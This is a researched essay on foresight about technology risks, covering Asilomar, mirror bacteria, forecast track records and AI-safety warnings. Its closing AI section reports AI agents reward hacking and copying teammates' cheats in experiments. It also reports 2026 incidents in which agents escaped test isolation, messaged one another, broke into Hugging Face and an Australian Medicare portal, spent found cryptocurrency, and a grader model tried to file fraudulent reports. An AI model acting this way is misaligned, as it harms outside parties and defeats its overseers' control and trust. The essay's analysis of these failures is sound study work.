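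Evidence then accumulated that the danger was small. Biologists learned that bacteria often exchange DNA with other species in nature, so the new combinations were less novel than they had seemed. In 1979 American researchers tested a risk close to the one originally feared. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. The NIH relaxed its rules in steps, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions.

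### Skill, a false alarm or luck

Berg regards Asilomar as a success. He believes scientists won public trust by warning about their own work, accepting limits on it and letting reporters watch. The pause lasted only about seven months. The conference also improved general laboratory safety, which had become poor because many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes.

Others thought the scientists had frightened themselves and the public over nothing. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind. At Asilomar he voted against the organisers' statement, as did two other prominent biologists, Stanley Cohen and Joshua Lederberg. Cohen and Boyer later complained that the atmosphere had made people afraid to vote as they thought. The critics were largely right about the facts. Grace concludes that the dangers were "close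 to non-existent". That makes Asilomar a false alarm in the same sense as saccharin, though officials corrected it in a few years rather than 23.

Caution can be reasonable even when the alarm proves false. Many who wanted caution thought an accident unlikely, but even a small chance of spreading cancer through the population would easily justify a seven-month delay. Scientists still disagree about whether the biologists of 1975 should have known that the risk was small. The biologists knew that laboratory mutants are usually weak, but they did not know how freely bacteria swap genes, and probably no evidence then available could have settled how dangerous the experiments were.

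The absence of an epidemic does not show whether the precautions worked, because there would have been no epidemic without them either. They might well have failed against a real danger, since the weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their makers believed. In Grace's example of how little modest precautions can achieve, a dangerous organism would escape about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. The procedures would prevent half the illness if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it destroys civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month.

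Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop promising work because of a possible harm, and can relax the rules when evidence comes in. It is much less certain that they would have abandoned a valuable field for good. Some participants believed on principle that nobody should restrict science, and many wanted above all to keep outsiders from regulating them. It also helped that they were dealing with experiments and not yet with products on sale, because the risks of research have generally been easier to manage, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

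### What the meeting left out

The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the social effects of genetic engineering, such as its use to select or alter people. The historian Sheldon Krimsky criticised them for considering mainly the experiments scientists already wanted to do, and not what companies or armies might do with the technique. Berg and Baltimore defend the restriction because they think a conference of scientists can settle a scientific question but not a moral dispute, such as the one over stem cells. They may be right that a wider agenda would have produced no agreement.

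But in the 1970s the Soviet Union was building up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed biological weapons and tried to make germs resist antibiotics by genetic methods. One of the working groups at Asilomar did warn about military uses and call for a treaty against them. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the meeting and banned such weapons, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet programme continued. Baltimore told Grace that natural germs still make more promising weapons than artificial ones, so the omission of weapons may have done less damage than it could have.

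Baltimore recalled that participants at the meeting spent little time on dangers more than five years away, because they had enough to do dealing with what was already possible. Their rules also assumed that engineered organisms would stay in the laboratory. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of discussions at the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, points out that equating containment with safety does not work for crops and microbes intended for release.

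### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned against creating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. Proteins are built from left-handed molecules and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

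Such a bacterium might function normally, because all its parts would fit one another. But immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses that kill bacteria. *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life* (Hunt, 2024) reports the group's fear that mirror bacteria could spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including people. The scientists expected that making one would take at least a decade, even with an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project.

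Mirror bacteria would have trouble finding food, because they could not use many ordinary nutrients. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. The reply is that some nutrients, such as carbon dioxide and fatty acids, have no handedness, and that even slow-growing bacteria can multiply if few of them die. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a pond double every day, but predators and viruses kill enough of them to keep their numbers level. If mirror bacteria doubled only every ten days but nothing killed them, their numbers would rise by a factor of 2³⁶·⁵, or nearly 100 billion, in a year. These figures are invented, and the growth would stop when food ran out.

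Nobody knows that yet. A member of the American Association of Immunologists complained in AAI (2025) that the warning included too little about the immune system's ability to respond and the drugs that might help. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that computer simulations have since suggested few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, while the evidence that the bacteria could evade the immune system is less certain. Researchers can safely test parts of the question by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, but they cannot run an equivalent of the 1979 mouse experiment without first making the bacteria they fear.

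### What has happened since the warning

Biologists saw the danger long before 2024. A group writing in *Science* warned in 1992 that mirror organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life", yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to researchers who hoped to build mirror cells. Funders in China and Europe supported related work. The later warning came partly from someone paid to look for risks. According to Ornes, in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, a member of the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, suggested looking into mirror life, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT began to study it with the organisation's money.

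Several of the 38 scientists had hoped to create mirror life but gave up that goal after studying the risks, as Berg had given up his experiment, though with much more time to spare. Think Global Health reports that, as far as its authors know, everyone who was trying to make mirror bacteria has stopped. Several American funders have refused to pay for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. By February 2026, though, the major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium, and Britain's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

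The United States Government (2026) has since barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, under a policy issued on 20 July. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The policy does not stop privately funded work, and doing so would require a new law. As of September, no country had banned mirror life by law, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

Halting work toward mirror bacteria would disrupt few people now, because almost nobody has a career or a business that depends on them. Some researchers think it is imprudent to call for moratoriums before anyone has shown that mirror life is possible (Congressional Research Service, 2025), but waiting for proof would be much riskier than it was with gene splicing. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that the first successful experiment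 might also be the point when containment becomes impossible. The biologists at Asilomar could allow cautious experiments and adjust the rules as they learned, but that method could fail the first time it was used with mirror bacteria.

Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to work with other scientific powers, especially China, and to promise never to make mirror life even if it suspects that others are trying. Without cooperation, one group can undo the restraint of another, as Joliot-Curie did when he published a paper that ended Szilard's secrecy. The proposal would be difficult to carry out even without the new American policy, which also bars federal funding for life-science research in China and other "countries of concern". The policy does not prohibit talks about shared limits, but scientists who cannot work together will find it harder to know what the other side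 is doing.

Restraint will be harder when research that leads towards a danger also leads to a useful product. Mirror proteins could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make them easier to produce. It would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, would prefer that nobody built a mirror ribosome, but told Ireland that he could accept one if nobody ever put it into a living organism or a synthetic cell. Drug companies would then have a reason to develop most of the technology, and everyone who used it would have to respect that limit.

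## Technology forecasts that have been checked against events

People can pick examples to argue that foresight is possible or that it is impossible. Clark warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, but Lovelock saw no conceivable hazard in CFCs. Scored forecasts are harder to pick selectively, because the scorer has to take a whole set, including the forgotten ones. In the best-known sets, people got at most about half of their bold predictions about technology right, and some were far too confident. On a few slow-moving political questions, forecasters did well even 25 years ahead. Hardly any of the forecasts concerned side effects.

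### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it is clear what event was predicted and by what date, and if there is a way to find out whether it happened. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy includes a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. That is easy to check, and the true figure was about 370. The review also includes a 1964 forecast that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000. That could mean one vaccine against everything or ordinary vaccines that most people can get, so nobody can say whether the forecast came true.

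If the forecaster also gives a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score:

score = (*f* − *x*)²

Here *f* is the probability, and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores

(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens

(0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence makes the average score worse. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who says 70 percent will score 0.21 on average, and one who says it is certain to happen will score 0.30.

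A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. Predicting that Norway will not build a nuclear weapon, for example, takes little skill. Scorers therefore compare forecasters with a simple rule, such as always predicting no change or extending the current trend.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser wanted to know how much a grant-maker could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He looked for large collections of forecasts that someone had already scored, then paid for a new study, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them.

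Many of the forecasts were too vague to check, and others were precise but nobody had collected the figures needed to check them. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the scorers could find no count for that exact year. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, which made it hard to judge someone who was right half the time, a good result at 50 percent confidence but a poor one at 90. The scorers usually had no simple rule or poll from the time to show how hard the questions had been. Forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since nobody seemed to be planning to check their forecasts.

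Even where one method did better than another, the studies could not show why. Muehlhauser also doubted that forecasts on questions such as which party would control a legislature had much bearing on the ones he needed to make. These limits don't show that long-range forecasting fails, and people who say it always fails have no better evidence than people who say it works.

### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

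In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each one. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that the panel judged about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate.

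Albright's panel judged about 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap missile defence. Computers had been getting cheaper for years, so forecasters could extend that trend, but they had no such trend for hibernation.

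Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. If that means they gave each forecast a 90 percent chance, their Brier score was

0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50 percent every time. They also said elsewhere that they were not trying to predict the future, so this may be a little unfair. But they gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds that ran as high as five to one in favour. As Muehlhauser points out, they must have thought the first hundred likelier than that.

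### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years ahead

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to estimate the chance that each of about 20 countries would test and declare a nuclear weapon within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various countries' borders would change. By 2022, all the 10-year and 25-year forecasts had come due. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the results in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

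| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

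Specialists made more accurate forecasts than non-specialists about nuclear weapons at every time horizon, but not about borders. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists gave the countries that did go nuclear (India, Pakistan and North Korea) an average chance of 72 percent, compared with 52 percent from non-specialists. They also gave lower chances than non-specialists to the countries that did not go nuclear, so they were not simply more alarmed. They did worse on Iran, to which they gave 52 percent.

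In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and his co-authors discuss why specialists might forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than border changes. A country needs particular materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can learn what they are. Borders change for many local reasons, and no one is an expert on every separatist movement.

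The reply also shows what would have happened if a government had acted whenever a specialist put the five-year chance of a nuclear test at 30 percent or more. It would have acted on 82 percent of the forecasts about tests that took place and only 4 percent of the others. Because tests are rare, that means nine correct alarms and about eleven false ones. All nine correct alarms concerned the same event, Pakistan's 1998 tests.

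The result calls for caution because only 15 of the 47 forecasters were nuclear specialists and only three countries changed status. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a chance, and they attribute the success partly to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

Specialists in the 1997 group put the risk of nuclear war over 25 years at 11 percent, and the others put it at 18 percent. The specialists scored better because there was no war, but they would have scored worse if there had been one. The Brier score is poorly suited to disasters of this kind. If a disaster happens, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.98, hardly worse than the 0.90 for a forecast of 5 percent. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, which would give these two forecasts 4.6 and 3.0.

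### Did the futurists do well or badly?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, argued in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that people forecast technology tolerably well. He had a stake in the answer because he was defending his own long-range forecasts about AI. He commissioned the firm Arb Research to collect predictions from the non-fiction of three science-fiction writers, who were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Most of the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead. When ambiguous cases and near misses are left out, Isaac Asimov was right 44 percent of the time, Arthur C. Clarke 47 percent and Robert Heinlein 32 percent.

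In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict later that year. He chose futurists from a Wikipedia list and graded their predictions strictly as written. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold claims about accelerating progress, scored 7 percent, Patrick Dixon 10 percent, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent.

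Much of the gap comes from the choice of forecasters. Luu did not score the three novelists, and he accepts that they would still beat the futurists he scored under stricter marking. He objects that Karnofsky left near misses out of the count, but the omission makes only a modest difference. If every ambiguous case and near miss counts as a failure, which is harsher than Luu proposes, Asimov falls to 35 percent, Clarke to 40 and Heinlein to 28. A bigger problem is that Arb gave credit for statements that something "may well" happen, which Luu would not score at all because they can never be wrong.

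Karnofsky and Luu disagree about Kurzweil. Volunteers had rated 105 of his 1999 predictions about 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky relied on a count of all the individual ratings, about 12 percent of which were "true". Luu instead averaged the ratings for each prediction, and only three of the 105 averages rounded to "true". Luu is right that the combined count is unreliable, because volunteers skipped questions, which gave some predictions more weight than others. But his own method is severe. If two people rate a prediction true and a third rates it false, the average is 2.3, which rounds only to "weakly true". By either method, most of what Kurzweil expected by 2019 had not happened.

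Karnofsky and Luu also asked different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether people can make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true, regardless of how confident they were. By that standard, 45 percent is respectable, since most inventions that people imagine never arrive. Luu wanted to know whether anyone should rely on such predictions. Someone reading Kahn and Wiener in 1967 could not have known that they would be right about business computers and wrong about hibernation, and the confidence Kahn and Wiener expressed would not have helped.

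Luu found better forecasts among people who knew their subject in detail, including Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, whose memos predicted that the web browser would become important. He admits that he picked these people from memory because they had been right, so his examples can't be used to estimate how often experts succeed.

### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

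Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened. MATH is a set of competition math problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and QuALITY is a test of understanding long passages.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
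| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have made all four mistakes, so they are not independent. The forecasters also overestimated progress in two other technologies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

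The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may be partly due to a general optimism about their own subjects. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to forecasters' views of the risk of human extinction, so the results give little help in deciding whose predictions of AI disaster to trust.

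### Have AI forecasters caught up?

AI systems now make forecasts too. In ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, according to Epoch AI. Some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates others from databases of figures such as share prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute reported the same for several models in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

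"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the difference could be due to chance, which doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, raised further objections in *Not So Fast*. The human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters rarely updated their answers and worked largely alone rather than in their usual teams, which are more accurate. One AI model's forecasts also matched the market prices it was shown almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.994, so it may have done little more than copy them.

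Good Judgment has a commercial reason to say this, but an independent check supports part of it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) looked at the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. On market questions, 442 scored worse than a program that simply repeated the market price they had been given, and none reliably beat that price. But the superforecasters didn't reliably beat it either, so this doesn't prove that humans are better forecasters.

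In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander says he thinks the best human forecasters and the best AI systems are now too close to separate, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, humans came first and second and an AI system came third. Good Judgment replies that in every one of Metaculus's quarterly comparisons, its professional forecasters had beaten AI systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI will never forecast geopolitical events much better than trained people, because so much of the remaining error is due to chance.

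On short-term questions, the evidence supports Alexander's view that the gap is small. AI systems kept improving after July 2024, while the human scores stayed fixed. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. But almost all of this evidence covers days, weeks or months. Good Judgment noted in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the questions settled so far were mostly those with the shortest horizons.

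Alexander also asked two AI systems for a longer-range forecast, the probability that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. They gave estimates of 7 and 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong for the same reason. Nobody has yet tested whether AI could help people foresee harms decades ahead.

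### Few of these forecasts concern side effects

Nearly all of these forecasts are about what people will be able to do. Kahn and Wiener predicted that engineers would use nuclear explosives for mining, but their prediction did not cover the effects of the radiation. The United States tried the idea and gave it up in the 1970s, partly because the explosions left radioactive gas and debris, so a side effect helped make the forecast wrong. The AI questions settled by 2025 likewise concerned test scores and a medal, and most of the tournament's questions about catastrophe have end dates of 2030 or 2100.

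Luu found that almost all the futurists he reviewed saw only the benefits of new technology. Several predicted that factories and shops would get goods exactly when they needed them, but none mentioned that such a system would break down easily, as supply chains did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Pessimists were no more accurate. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed this to the 1970s and 1980s.

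The 1972 forecast of carbon dioxide is a rare prediction of a side effect that gave both a number and a date. Its figure for the rise by 2000 was about a quarter too high, a much smaller error than Arrhenius made about timing. Forecasts of nuclear proliferation nearly fit this description, since they concern what happened after the bomb existed. More often, predictions of harm are too vague to score. Asimov wrote that the effects of waste and pollution would become "more apparent and unbearable with time". Arb marked this as right, but Luu declined to mark it because it only said that an existing trend would continue.

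Somebody has to think of a harm before anyone can ask how likely it is, and better scoring cannot change that. A forecasting tournament in 1926 could have included a question about how much lead city air would contain by 1961, and Hunt's estimate would have scored very badly. But nobody in 1930 could have written a question about refrigerants and the ozone layer, because nobody had connected them.

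## Artificial intelligence from the first warnings to 2026

Decades before anyone could build a machine capable of escaping human control, mathematicians warned that one might. In 2016, AI researchers described the faults that in 2026 led systems from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to break into another company's computers. These warnings about AI accidents were early and fairly good, but OpenAI still did not act on signs of trouble for about seven weeks. Hardly anyone seems to have given a comparable warning about how chatbots would affect homework.

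### Turing, Wiener and Good

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip people, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He did not explain how this would happen, so an official who heard him would have had nothing to act on.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the common claim that nothing can come out of a machine that someone has not put into it. He pointed to a draughts program that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the person who wrote it. He saw two dangers in such machines. A machine carries out its instructions literally, so its owner had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". It may also act faster than people can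 follow, so they may not know when to switch it off.

In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. In another, a machine trained on war games wins a real war by the games' scoring but destroys the country it was meant to defend. Wiener did not predict when such things might happen. He mentioned that friends expected chess programs to reach master level within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make that forecast himself. A program first earned an American master's rating in 1983, 23 years later.

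I. J. Good, a statistician who broke codes with Turing during the war, considered what would happen if a machine surpassed people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good (1966) called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage tend to leave out that condition. They also leave out the paper's opening line, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Like Arrhenius on warming, Good looked forward to the process he described, but in 1998 he wrote that he suspected the word "survival" in that line should be "extinction".

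### Five problems named in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues took a more practical approach. They listed five ways a badly designed system could cause an accident, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (a side effect), or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it (reward hacking). Its owner might not have time to check its work often enough. It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in a socket. What it learned in an office might also be wrong in a factory. The researchers expected reward hacking to become more common as AI systems and their surroundings grew more complex.

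Confirmation came within months, when OpenAI described in December 2016 a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) then turned such problems into small test worlds. Two standard learning programs became good at earning the points they could see but failed the tests of whether they were doing what the designer wanted. Their failure was unsurprising because neither program had any way to distinguish what the designer wanted from what earned points.

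The people who gave this warning went on to build the technology. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah helped found Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, which Amodei now runs. In 2023 the heads of both companies told a Senate subcommittee that they were committed to keeping AI under human control, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither company can say, as GM did about lead, that it had no data when it began selling its product.

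### How cheating pays

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. Developers train many AI systems by having them attempt a task repeatedly. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader is usually a program or another AI model, because people cannot read millions of attempts. If the grader wrongly gives a high score to an attempt that cheats, training makes cheating more common.

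Suppose that training multiplies each kind of behaviour in proportion to how often it earns a reward. Honest attempts succeed a share *p* of the time, and the grader catches a share *c* of the cheats. Then

odds of cheating after *n* rounds = starting odds × ((1 − *c*)/*p*)ⁿ

If honest work succeeds half the time and the grader catches no cheating, the odds that an attempt is a cheat double with every round of training. A cheat that starts at one attempt in a thousand makes up half of all attempts after ten rounds. Flies become resistant to DDT by the same arithmetic. A grader that catches 90 percent of cheats would eliminate cheating on a task that honest work solves half the time. But if honest work solves the task only 5 percent of the time, the odds of cheating double every round even with that grader, and on an impossible task only cheating is ever rewarded. Real training is more complicated,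 but harder tasks do need better graders.

### Cheating that spreads

AI systems now do much of their work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser and often working in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) asked whether agents learn to cheat from one another, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

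When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats did not always prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer let through only 1 of 172, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, which was nearly always marked as rejected.

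In a larger experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30 percent of the agents were cheating, compared with 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

Cheating was unusually tempting in these experiments because honest code could never pass every test. A teammate's cheat gave agents both a working method and permission to use it, and the experiments cannot fully separate the two effects. The evidence that the habit lasts is mixed. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of the others. But the gap nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their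 second problem.

Not every model cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result is weak evidence for ranking the companies, because Vaid cites another team that found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. There is stronger evidence that developers who test agents one at a time can miss how they will behave in a group.

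### The break-in of July 2026

Something similar had already happened outside an experiment in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including one it did not plan to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for one another and to get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says reward hacking was a main cause.

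Impossible tasks had the effect we would expect from the formula above. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not.

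The incident and others that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 match all five problems on the 2016 list.

| Problem named in 2016 | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Agents broke into outside systems to look for test answers |
| Harmful side effects | The agents' activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services |
| Too little supervision | An automated grader marked some of an agent's answers correct although it had bypassed a website's access controls |
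| Dangerous behaviour while learning | Most of the cases arose while OpenAI was developing and testing models |
| Lessons carried into the wrong setting | Agents trained to work in teams also communicated on tasks they were meant to do alone |

The match is impressive, but some of it was guaranteed because the five categories are broad enough to cover most accidents with AI. Amodei and colleagues gave no dates or probabilities to score. Still, they identified the mechanism ten years in advance, and a company that took them seriously would have known what to watch for.

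OpenAI had programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. One team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand what they meant. Wiener had feared that machines would act too fast for people to step in, but in this case people had time and did not step in because nobody was watching the tests.

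Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports that Hugging Face told OpenAI weeks later. OpenAI says that its own alarm went off on 19 July, and that it linked the alarm to the attack the next day and then told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already announced a breach on 16 July. By OpenAI's dates, the delay in noticing was about ten days.

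### The Medicare portal and other cases

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the blocks on an Australian government website and read files that were not public. The website publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable".

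The delay in reporting OpenAI's Medicare breach was worse than the damage the breach caused. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's warning came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI took about 55 days to record the incident, which it did during a review of billions of old runs, and the other 29 to tell anyone in Australia. It sent the email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Australia's own systems had not detected the breach.

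By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In another, on 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to file fraudulent reports about its findings. Anthropic has admitted that its models also escaped from a test environment. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* says both companies largely blamed small operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard or impossible.

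Nobody outside the companies can tell how common such behaviour is. OpenAI says its reports are individual examples and do not show how often such incidents happen. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that the company acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public. Its staff knew in the spring that agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, but did not disclose it because they did not consider it a security incident. The company has since published disclosure rules that let any employee ask for a case to be investigated and made public (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

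### Homework

The idea of a machine that does schoolwork dates back at least to 1958, when the American children's novel *Danny Dunn and the Homework Machine* came out. A reasoned warning about such a machine is harder to find. When OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, in February 2019, it listed misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts and spam as the misuses it feared, but did not mention student essays.

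OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million users within two months. New York City's schools blocked it after about five weeks, then lifted the block in May 2023. More than a billion people now use AI. Education Week reported that in September 2026 New York barred younger pupils from using generative AI and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students.

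Nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, schools still have little evidence about how AI affects learning, so it is unclear how much harm there is to manage. A Stanford review in November 2026 found 1,686 papers on AI and learning, but only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or set exercises than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

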